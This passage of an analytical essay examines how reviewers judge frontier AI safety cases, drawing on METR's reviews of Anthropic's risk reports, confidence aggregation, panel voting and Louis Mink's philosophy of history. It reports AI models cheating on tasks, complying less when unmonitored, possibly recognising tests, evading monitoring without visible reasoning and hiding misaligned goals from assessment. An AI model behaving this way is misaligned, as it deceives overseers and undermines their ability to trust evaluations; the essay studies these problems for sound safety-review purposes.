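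METR was "uncertain" about a central claim, the third of Anthropic's general claims about Opus 4.6, which is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous, coherent misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR did not think Anthropic's evidence convincingly supported this. It agreed with the second claim, which only reports that the assessment found no evidence of such goals. But that finding is weak evidence about the model's goals unless the third claim is also true. The two claims match Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between what someone measured and what the measurement means.

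METR had two main reasons for its doubt. The first was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of them as artificial. The second was misbehaviour found elsewhere. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though its methods for detecting cheating were not identical. In outside research, Opus 4.6 also complied with unwanted instructions less often when it had reason to think nobody was monitoring it. METR did not consider any of this proof of coherent dangerous goals, but it thought an assessment that had missed these behaviours might have missed worse ones.

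The same doubt applies to three of the eight pathways in the 2026 report: subtle underperformance on safety research, poisoned training data, and sabotage of decisions in major governments. Anthropic relied partly on the alignment assessment to argue that the risk from each was small, so METR only "mostly" agreed. METR's table lists these as three separate reservations, but one error in the alignment assessment could mean that the risk is higher for all three.

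METR had raised a milder form of this objection in 2025. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which never appears in the chain of thought because the model doesn't need to spell it out. METR could discount this possibility because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, but this reason was weaker for Opus 4.6. In METR's preliminary tests, the earlier Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently even with its written reasoning switched off, and METR thought Opus 4.6 probably could too.

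METR (2026) still agreed that catastrophic sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. This evidence is good for ruling out a model that is obviously dangerous, or far more capable than anyone had noticed. It is weaker against a model that would misbehave only when it had an unusual opportunity, which would probably also get through its first weeks without incident. It also doesn't exist before release, so a reviewer advising on whether to release the model would have to do without it.

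### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's third review concerns the risk that a model could automate research and development and so cause a catastrophe, for example by greatly accelerating AI progress. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6. The model already scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead.

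Anthropic's key question to 16 people was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around the model. According to the *System Card* (2026) published with Opus 4.6, three at first said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

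One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) called this a significant problem with how the evidence was presented and expected Anthropic to correct it. The correct result is that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

Even if all 16 respondents had said no, the survey would have been weak evidence of a "very low" chance that the model could do the job. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. If every respondent had put the chance at 30%, which is not "very low", each would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

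METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several features of the survey that could also have pushed answers downwards. The form told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model required ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards. The heading above the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could not have found anyone who had misread the question in the other direction. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. It also doubted that respondents could answer such questions accurately, because its own earlier trials had found that developers judged AI's effect on their work poorly.

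METR's claim-by-claim method was good at exposing the further steps between the survey and the conclusion. Anthropic assumed that AI research would become automatable no later than other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it. Anthropic also assumed that the risk would stay low as long as AI research was not fully automated. METR was "uncertain" about this step. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, research could still accelerate enormously.

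METR judged that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish" the conclusion, but that the conclusion was true. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and called some of the issues critical if the answers were not good enough. METR could therefore have graded the same flaw in the survey differently because of facts unrelated to the survey.

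A reviewer can judge how risky the model is and, separately, whether the developer's argument supports its conclusion. Reviewing a safety case mainly requires the second judgement, because the developer bears the burden of proof. By that standard, Anthropic's argument about automated research failed, even though METR thought the model posed very little risk of this kind. A reader told only that METR "agreed" with Anthropic would not learn that the argument failed.

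### How many findings become "very low"

Anthropic summarises its assessments of misalignment in a short phrase. The phrases it has used since 2025 are very similar.

| Assessment | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
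| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Risk report of August 2026 | Low |

These phrases don't specify a probability, so they can't be compared with an estimate in the way that a numerical objective of the kind Buhl and colleagues suggest could be. "Very low" described the risk from both the earlier models and Mythos Preview, although Anthropic acknowledged that the risk had risen with Mythos Preview. Even reviewers can use the terms inconsistently. In its 2025 review, METR agrees in the summary that the risk from Opus 4 is "low" and in the main text that it is "very low", which would be different ratings on Anthropic's current scale.

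Many of the steps from the findings to the rating are also hard to reconstruct. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that they were not a significant safety risk for a model at that level of ability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. This may well be right, but it is a holistic judgement about how the errors, the model's limits and the remaining safeguards combine. METR had made a related complaint about Opus 4.6, that Anthropic never said how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before this counted as a sign of dangerous goals. In 2025 METR had also asked Anthropic to identify which pieces of evidence would change its conclusion if they turned out differently. With both pieces of information, a reader could work out at least roughly when the rating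 should change.

The reasoning for Claude Opus 5 is easier to follow, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model derives its rating from an earlier rating of Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, showed no new concerning alignment properties, and had no hidden abilities that reduced confidence in the assessment, so it rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low too. This step is close to a decomposed judgement, since a second person could get from the three findings to the rating without reading the other 190 pages. The reviewer also does not have to establish from scratch that a model is safe.

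In a comparison of this kind, any mistake in the older model's rating carries over to the new model's rating. The two models also have to be similar in the ways that matter. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that its alignment was unlikely to be dramatically different. METR, which had private information about the changes in training, thought the changes were too large for this argument to give much reassurance. It asked for experiments showing that changes of this size had made little difference before.

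About three weeks after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic published its August risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. This rating differs somewhat in scope from the one in the Opus 5 system card, since a system card covers one new model and a risk report covers all of the company's models and safeguards at the time of publication. But the system card relied on an older rating from the same series of risk reports, and a few incidents were enough to raise that rating by one level. This should also reduce confidence in the comparison.

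In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that in the August report Anthropic concedes versions of several of his objections without changing its conclusions. As with other holistic verdicts, readers can't tell whether Anthropic weighed these objections or just set them aside. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

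Sometimes a developer can avoid relying on an uncheckable claim. For Opus 5, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It treated the model as if it could and applied the corresponding safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model. The safety argument then depends on the safeguards working rather than on the model lacking the ability, and testers can at least attack the safeguards directly.

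A developer can assume the worst only if its safeguards are good enough for the worst case. Anthropic did not make this assumption about novel weapons. It concluded that Opus 5 was below that threshold, largely because it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be the stronger model in this domain. Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests and sometimes done slightly better, so the conclusion depended on other evidence.

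### Judging the risk, or judging compliance

A reviewer can also assess the risk without starting from the developer's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The pilot studied the risk that AI agents used inside these companies could operate outside the companies' control. METR chose the questions itself, so a danger that a developer had left out of its own report would not necessarily be missing from the review. METR still depended on the companies for information about their internal use of AI. It states that, except where it says otherwise, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions, but this assurance does not cover evidence that a company may have withheld from METR.

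Legal duties add another kind of check. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws and applies to the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. Anthropic has a similar compliance framework. Each company writes its own description of how it will assess its models.

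Checking compliance with such a framework is mostly decomposed work. An auditor can check separately whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether it published the required reports. But a company can follow its own procedure perfectly and still misjudge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a framework required a staff survey before each release, for example, a compliance auditor could confirm that Anthropic had asked 16 people and recorded their answers. It took a reviewer of the argument to notice that "unlikely" could mean anything up to 50%.

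## Can verdicts on the claims be combined into a verdict on the case?

METR rated each of Anthropic's claims separately but gave no rule for combining those ratings into its overall verdict. A regulator who wanted a rule would probably start with a strict one, which accepts a case only if every claim that the conclusion depends on passes. But even when every claim passes comfortably, the case may still be quite likely to contain a false one.

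### Ten claims at 95%

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true doesn't change how likely the others are, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A reviewer who is nearly sure of each claim should therefore think it only somewhat more likely than not that all ten are true.

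The claims in a safety case are seldom independent, but a reviewer who doesn't know how they are related can still work out limits, known as Fréchet bounds. All ten claims together can't be more probable than any one of them, so the upper limit is 0.95. For the lower limit, call the reviewer's doubt about a claim dᵢ = 1 − P(cᵢ), which here is 0.05. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The probability that at least one claim is false is therefore at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, which leaves at least 0.50 for all ten being true. In general,

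max(0, 1 − Σdᵢ) ≤ P(c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ) ≤ min P(cᵢ)

Both limits can occur. The probability that all ten claims are true is 0.50 if no two are ever false together, because their 0.05 chances of failure then add up to 0.50. It is 0.95 if all the claims fail in exactly the same circumstances, for example because they all depend on the same monitoring software.

If the reviewer can't check the tenth claim and has no idea how likely it is, the lower limit drops to 0 and the upper limit stays at 0.95. More work on the other nine claims won't raise the lower limit.

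*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines one of the many claims in a published template for a cyber-misuse safety case, that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven separate probabilities. To be 95% confident in it, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven, including that executives would switch off a profitable system within a day.

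The team also noticed that a more thorough case can get a lower total. A developer who replaces one vague claim with five precise ones, and supports each with evidence, has five claims that can be doubted instead of one, and may end up with a lower total than if they had kept the vague claim. A low total can therefore result from careful writing as well as from a weak case.

### The preface and the courtroom

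In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described a version of this problem, now known as the paradox of the preface. An author believes every statement in her book and has good grounds for each. She also knows that long books contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some of her statements are surely false. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

A reviewer who accepts any claim at 95% or above is in the same position. If he accepts ten claims that together imply the conclusion, under the strict rule he must also accept the conclusion, even though the probability that all ten are true may be as low as 50%. He could keep the rule by raising the standard for each claim as the number of claims grows. To guarantee 95% overall with ten claims, he would need 99.5% for each.

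A safety case's list of residual doubts is like a preface in which an author admits that the book probably contains errors. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that the length of this list matters. They distinguish doubts that are negligible however many there are from minor ones that could together become serious. For example, people may have to review by hand the warnings that an automatic software checker could not resolve. Ten such warnings might be acceptable when a hundred would not.

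L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar difficulty in civil trials in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A plaintiff may have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, both that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If the two are independent and each is 70% likely, the plaintiff wins, though the probability that both are true is only 49%. Cohen concluded that courts do not reason with ordinary probability. He proposed an "inductive" probability that grades a claim by the relevant tests it has survived. On this scale, a combination of claims is as well supported as its weakest member.

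Safety engineers think somewhat like this when they ask which defeaters have been ruled out. But Cohen's rule is too lenient for deployment decisions, because it would give the same grade to a case with one weak claim and a case with forty equally weak claims. The rule always gives the upper bound, which is right only if the claims fail together.

The 60% from the first example is also easy to misread as the probability that the system is safe. It is the probability that every claim in the argument is true, and a system may be safe even if the argument for its safety fails. METR reached this combination of verdicts about Anthropic's staff survey. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that takes both possibilities into account:

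R = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₂

Here p is the reviewer's confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk the reviewer would estimate without the argument. Suppose a developer argues that the risk is one in ten million per year, and the reviewer would otherwise have estimated one in a thousand. If p is 0.60, the overall risk is about one in 2,500. Even if p is 0.99, it is about one in 100,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, and the developer's case does little to help the reviewer estimate R₂.

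### Which rule fits the argument?

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend calculating confidence either by multiplying the confidence in each claim or by adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend either method for general use. Both gave very low confidence in the top-level claim, more or less regardless of how good the argument was. They now choose the calculation according to how the lower claims support the upper one, and illustrate the difference with three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

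| How the claims support the upper claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their relationship is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Multiply, taking the earlier claims as true | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
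| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | Weighted average | 0.87 |
| Each covers the same risk, and the weaker ones add nothing | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each covers the same risk by an independent method | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three verdicts can therefore give a doubt of 45% or 0.3%. The last four results are also higher than 0.80, the upper bound on the probability that all three claims are true, so they must measure something other than that probability. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that these results measure how much of the worry about the upper claim the lower claims have removed. This makes sense when two kinds of test look for the same fault, since either could find it. But if a system is safe only when three separate barriers all hold, averaging the confidence in them gives an answer that is too high.

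Somebody has to support the claim that two methods are independent. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a developer is 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from an automatic analysis of the code, that a program contains no unreachable code. Combining these as independent methods gives 99.5%. The developer is only 90% sure that the methods are independent and sufficient, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.90 and get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which seems wrong. The calculation counts both methods as worthless if there is a flaw in how they are combined, but the developer would still have the test results if the methods turned out to be related.

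A second person could repeat any calculation in the table if told which one to use, but to choose one she would have to read the argument and understand why its author thinks these claims are enough. The reviewer makes this judgement before doing any arithmetic, and here it affects the result more than any plausible disagreement about whether a claim deserves 80% or 85%.

### Evidence that can be wrong together

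Ten necessary claims are more likely to all be true if they share a cause than if they were independent, as in the example where every claim depends on the same monitoring software. But a shared cause weakens ten pieces of evidence for a single claim. If they can all be wrong for the same reason, ten agreeing results may support the claim little more than one would.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists combining correlated evidence as one of the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" of safety research, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In the paper's example, AI agents write ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. If all ten share a mistaken assumption about what drives a model's behaviour, scheming may be much more likely than it appears, even if the papers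 have no other flaws.

The effect can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming. Each "safe" report then doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ten independent "safe" reports multiply those odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a reviewer who started at even odds should put the probability of scheming at 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

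Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.8 whatever the model is like. The probability of ten "safe" reports is then

- if the model is safe: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107
- if the model is scheming: 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0216

and the probability of scheming is 0.0216 / (0.0216 + 0.107), or about 17%.

The possible flaw also makes each paper slightly less reliable, since a scheming model now gets a "safe" report 48% of the time instead of 40%. But this accounts for very little of the change, because ten independent papers with that 48% error rate would still bring the probability of scheming down to about 0.6%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the papers are wrong together.

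Further papers of the same kind barely lower the probability of scheming. It is about 18% after five "safe" reports and about 17% after ten, and it never falls below 16.6% however many the agents write. One more "safe" report, from a paper that does not depend on the assumption, would lower it to about 9%. If a reviewer instead investigated the assumption and reduced the chance that it is false from 20% to 5%, the probability of scheming after the original ten papers would be about 5%. Testing the shared assumption is therefore much more useful than commissioning an eleventh paper that depends on it.

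Combining the verdicts requires knowing what they have in common. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of correlation. AI agents may share training data and weights, human reviewers may share biases, and the research itself may share methods and concepts. A reviewer can easily notice that two papers use the same technique, but comparing papers in pairs is not always enough, because three or more papers can be dependent even when every pair is independent. A change in the model can also create a new common cause of failure. If a model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

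A reviewer could ask an agent to select a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to consider. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the reviewer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

DeepMind's nine configuration-file tasks are a smaller example of the same problem.

### Drawing the dependencies

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram for calculations of this kind. Each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow shows that one node depends on another. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes it depends on. The calculation about the ten papers can be drawn as a simple network, with arrows to every paper from the shared assumption and from the true state of the model.

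Bloomfield and Rushby work through a network for software testing. Programmers write the software from a specification of what it should do, and testers use the same specification to build the tool that determines whether the software passes. If the specification is wrong, both may be wrong, and the tool may pass faulty software. With Bloomfield and Rushby's numbers, correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time. When they also require a check, before testing begins, that the specification is clear enough to test against, the pass rate for incorrect software falls to 13%.

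They admit that they made these numbers up, and think the relationships in such a model are more informative than the values. A reviewer can change one probability, see how the conclusion changes, and learn which doubt deserves more work. In conference slides, NCC Group (2024) similarly says the purpose of such calculations is to explore tradeoffs, "not deliver verdict"; the evaluators give the verdict in their sentencing statement.

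Software can't draw the network from a safety-case diagram, because the diagram shows which claims support which but not their shared causes. Someone has to think of those causes and add the arrows. A network is therefore useful for dependencies that a reviewer already suspects, but it omits any that nobody has noticed.

### Attempts to put numbers on confidence

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed many ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used related theories that distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the example to see whether the result remained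 plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques and had no suitable worked example for the other three.

One technique gave a score of 0.80 to a system with 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence about one hazard from good to very bad, the score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards hid the problem. They then described nineteen of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, and the score dropped to 0.08. The technique accepted the case at 0.77 and rejected it at 0.08, although the system and the evidence were the same.

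Another technique calculated confidence in the claim that a system was safe because its developer had dealt with every hazard on a list. In the published example, 85% confidence that the list was complete led to 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list's completeness to 0.1%, which is almost complete distrust, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

There was little evidence in the techniques' favour. The proposers of one technique had compared its results with the judgements of 31 master's students. The students' ratings differed from the technique's by roughly one step on a five-point scale, about as much as they differed from their own earlier ratings. But the proposers had also used the students' answers to set up the technique, so good agreement was to be expected. After a presentation on another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed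 that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on any of the twelve techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these failures because they check the logic first. A reviewer with 0.1% confidence in a list of hazards would reject the argument before calculating anything. They also call the objection about splitting and merging hazards contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally into separate claims. Where there is a choice, they say, the confidence in each claim should change with the division. Checking the logic first answers the most extreme examples well, and weighting each hazard by its share of the risk, as in their own weighted average, would make splitting hazards harmless.

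But a milder version of the first problem remains. Suppose a reviewer accepts twenty claims about hazards, nineteen at 99% and one at 80%. The equally weighted average is about 98%, although the probability that the system controls all twenty hazards can't be above 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby would want the reviewer to notice the weak claim in the individual figures and investigate it, but an executive who receives only the average can't tell that there is a weak claim.

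### Fifty simulated experts

Someone has to supply the probabilities, whichever rule is used. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried to get them from a language model using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to simulate 50 experts with roles such as futurist, economist and policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers stayed stable.

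The team first tried this on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, meaning its percentages were closer to how often things happened. But it also gave less extreme probabilities, which makes the result less impressive, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at telling which events will happen.

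The team then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber-misuse template. The panel put the probability that a model would scheme and resist fine-tuning at 19%, and gave the other seven probabilities between 62% and 73%. Those seven included the possibilities that serious attacks might stay undisclosed and that developers might have incentives not to shut a system down. When the team repeated the procedure ten times, the answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

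This consistency shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the answers are right, because nobody knows the true probability of any of these defeaters. The 50 experts also came from one model with one set of training data, so they clearly have the correlation that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. An error in GPT-4o-mini could affect both the economist and the futurist. A newer model would probably forecast better, but 50 experts generated from it would still have its errors in common.

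If the panel were right, at least one of the eight defeaters would probably hold, which would seriously undermine the template. The panel gave the most probable defeater a 73% chance, so the chance that none holds is at most 27%, and it would be about 0.03% if the defeaters were independent. These are not estimates for any real system, because the team expected developers to deal with most of the defeaters in a finished case. The panel's figures also do little to determine the combined probability when the relationship between the defeaters is unknown.

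### When several reviewers vote

A panel of reviewers faces another problem even if nobody uses probabilities. Suppose three reviewers consider the stealth branch of DeepMind's argument, setting aside the awareness branch. Each accepts the case only if they accept both claims.

| | Severe harm requires top-human stealth | The model lacks top-human stealth | Accept the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
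| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each claim passes by two votes to one, so a panel that votes on the claims and applies the strict rule accepts the case. If the same three reviewers vote directly on the case, they reject it by two votes to one, even though each of them has been consistent.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers call the general version the discursive dilemma. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that better voting rules can't fully remove it. Suppose a procedure has to work for any consistent set of individual opinions, treat all reviewers alike, and settle each question the same way, using only the votes on that question. Then for some sets of opinions, the group's answers will be incomplete or inconsistent.

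The Fréchet bound applies to votes as well as to probabilities. If a third of the panel rejects the first claim and a third rejects the second, as few as one third may accept both. The possible gap between support for each claim and support for all of them grows with the number of claims. If each of ten reviewers rejects a different one of ten claims, every claim passes by nine votes to one, but all ten reviewers reject the case. Each claim would need more than 95% of the votes to guarantee that a majority accepts the case.

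A panel can choose which vote to follow. Voting on the claims gives the developer reasons that match the decision, whereas a vote on the case may reject it even when most reviewers disagree with each specific objection. But the developer has the burden of proof, and it would be odd to say it had convinced a panel when most of the members were unconvinced. The panel would probably do best to treat the disagreement as a reason to continue the discussion, since reviewers B and C may each have found a real defeater that the other two missed.

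The conflict is harder to see when the panel divides the work. A large AI safety case might go to a security specialist, an evaluation specialist and a safety engineer, who each judge only the claims in their own field. If all the claims pass, the strict rule accepts the case even though none of them has considered the whole of it. The panel takes no separate vote on the whole case that could conflict with this result, so nobody learns how many of the specialists would have rejected the case after reading it through.

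### The case against long chains

In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called a common misuse of multiplication the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists many steps that an outcome requires, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. One of his examples was the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump roughly even odds at each.

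Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they estimate the probability of an outcome by breaking it into steps. They forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones, although a candidate who has survived three stages is evidently stronger than he seemed at the start. They are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome that skip some of the steps.

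Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain gives exactly the probability of the whole chain, provided each estimate takes the earlier steps as given. Estimating the steps this way raises the result from 0.61 to 0.76 in Bloomfield and Rushby's example with three claims. But in experiments published in 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found that people tend to overestimate the probability that several things will all happen. Someone who refuses to multiply may therefore be too confident in a long argument.

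If a reviewer of an AI safety case multiplies the probabilities of the claims that make a system safe, ignoring positive dependence between them makes the system look less safe than it is. If a developer instead multiplies the probabilities of the failures that would all have to occur for harm to result, the same mistake makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails once in a hundred times. Multiplication gives a one in a million chance that all three fail. Given only the three failure rates, the true chance could be anywhere from zero to one in a hundred, and it is one in a hundred if the same trick defeats all three safeguards. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest against arguments that harm is unlikely because many separate things would have to go wrong.

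Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a broader criticism in a 2014 essay. He contrasted "sequence thinking", which means reasoning along one chain of premises to a conclusion, with "cluster thinking", which means weighing the conclusions reached from several perspectives. One badly mistaken number can determine the decision in sequence thinking, whereas cluster thinking limits the influence of every perspective and gives less weight to less reliable ones, however extreme their conclusions. Karnofsky thought that cluster thinking generally leads to better decisions, but that sequence thinking is easier to explain and discuss and is good for developing ideas.

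METR's acceptance of Anthropic's conclusion about automated research resembles cluster thinking, because it rested on evidence from outside Anthropic's argument. Using several perspectives protects a reviewer against an error in any one of them but not against an error they all share, so the calculation about the ten papers applies here too. Limiting the influence of each perspective can also be dangerous in safety work. If four perspectives suggest that a model is safe and a fifth reveals a specific way it could cause a disaster, the reviewer should investigate the fifth rather than let the other four outweigh it.

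Cluster thinking is also hard for others to check, because the reviewer usually doesn't write down the weights. The Fréchet bounds still provide a partial check. If a reviewer is only 80% confident in one claim in a developer's argument, he can't consistently be 95% confident that all the claims are true. He can still be 95% confident that the system is safe, but some of that confidence has to come from outside the argument, and he should be able to name the source.

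## What do philosophers mean by synoptic and narrative judgement?

Bloomfield and Rushby leave the final decision to people who understand the whole case, and METR reached its overall verdicts on Anthropic's reports without a stated rule. Historians also make judgements of this kind. A historian may spend years establishing individual facts about a war and then say what kind of war it was, although no calculation leads from the facts to that conclusion. The American philosopher Louis Mink called this "synoptic judgement", meaning that the historian grasps many related things in one act of understanding. He thought it was a form of knowledge in its own right. He later asked how anyone could show that such a judgement is true, and found no accepted way to do so.

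### The view Mink opposed

Mink was arguing against positivism, which in this debate means the view that all real explanation has the form it has in natural science. James (2010), in *Louis Mink, “Postmodernism”, and the Vocation of Historiography*, traces his hostility to it back to his years as a graduate student at Yale. Carl Hempel had applied the positivist view to history in a 1942 article, "The Function of General Laws in History". To explain an event, Hempel held, is to deduce it from general laws and a description of the circumstances:

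L₁, …, Lₖ, C₁, …, Cₘ ⊢ E

Here each L is a law, each C is a circumstance, E is the statement that the event happened, and ⊢ means that E follows logically from the laws and circumstances. Hempel's example was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. One of the laws is that water expands when it freezes. The circumstances are that the radiator was full of water and the car stood outside in a frost.

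Mink (1970), in *History and Fiction as Modes of Comprehension*, presents the positivists' argument fairly. On this argument, someone who explains why an event happened claims that, given what came before, it had to happen, and only a law can justify that claim. Hempel later also allowed laws that only make an event probable. Historians rarely state laws of either kind. If they say that farmers left the American Dust Bowl for California because of drought and sandstorms, they seem to rely on a law that people move to places with better living conditions, but many people stay where they are. Hempel called such accounts "explanation sketches", because someone would still have to fill in the laws.

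In *The Autonomy of Historical Understanding* (1966), Mink argued that deduction from laws does not account for everything historians know, though he did not try to show that past events cannot be explained scientifically. He also rejected the assumption that a way of understanding is legitimate only if someone can set it out as an explicit method. Anyone who accepts a verdict on a safety case only if it follows from a stated rule makes the same assumption.

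### Grasping things together

A historian who makes a synoptic judgement interprets a complex process through its component events, the relations between them, their importance and their context. Mink explained this by starting from a mistake he found in the work of another philosopher, W. B. Gallie. Gallie had compared reading history to following a cricket match. Spectators do not know who will win, but they expect a result and can make sense of unpredictable events as steps towards it.

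Mink replied that Gallie had described a reader who doesn't know the ending, whereas historians and most of their readers do. Mink had never heard a historian complain that knowing the fate of the Spanish Armada spoiled Garrett Mattingly's book about it. A critic reading *King Lear* for the twentieth time is no longer curious about what will happen to Cordelia. Mink thought understanding comes from having followed a story, when the reader can hold its beginning and end in mind at once. He compared this to seeing a river from the air instead of drifting down it.

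William Faulkner's novel *The Sound and the Fury* is an extreme example. It opens with the impressions and memories of Benjy, a man with a severe intellectual disability, and these pages become clear only when the reader knows what comes later. Mink thought that every narrative works like this to some degree.

He distinguished three modes of comprehension, or ways of grasping many things together. A mechanical clock, an example from his later work, helps to show how they differ. The second use of the clock below is not his.

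- In the theoretical mode, a person understands the clock as an instance of general laws. Anyone who understands a clock through the principles of mechanics can understand a watermill in the same way.
- In the categoreal mode, a person understands the clock by placing it in a system of categories, for example as an instrument, a commodity or an antique.
- In the configurational mode, a person understands this particular clock as part of a web of events. Somebody made it, sold it, pawned it and got it back, and one day it stopped and its owner missed an appointment.

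Mink thought that none of these modes could replace the others. Mechanics can explain why a clock stopped, but not what it meant for the clock's owner to miss an appointment as a result. Synoptic judgement belongs to the configurational mode, which both historians and novelists use.

### Conclusions that stay in the book

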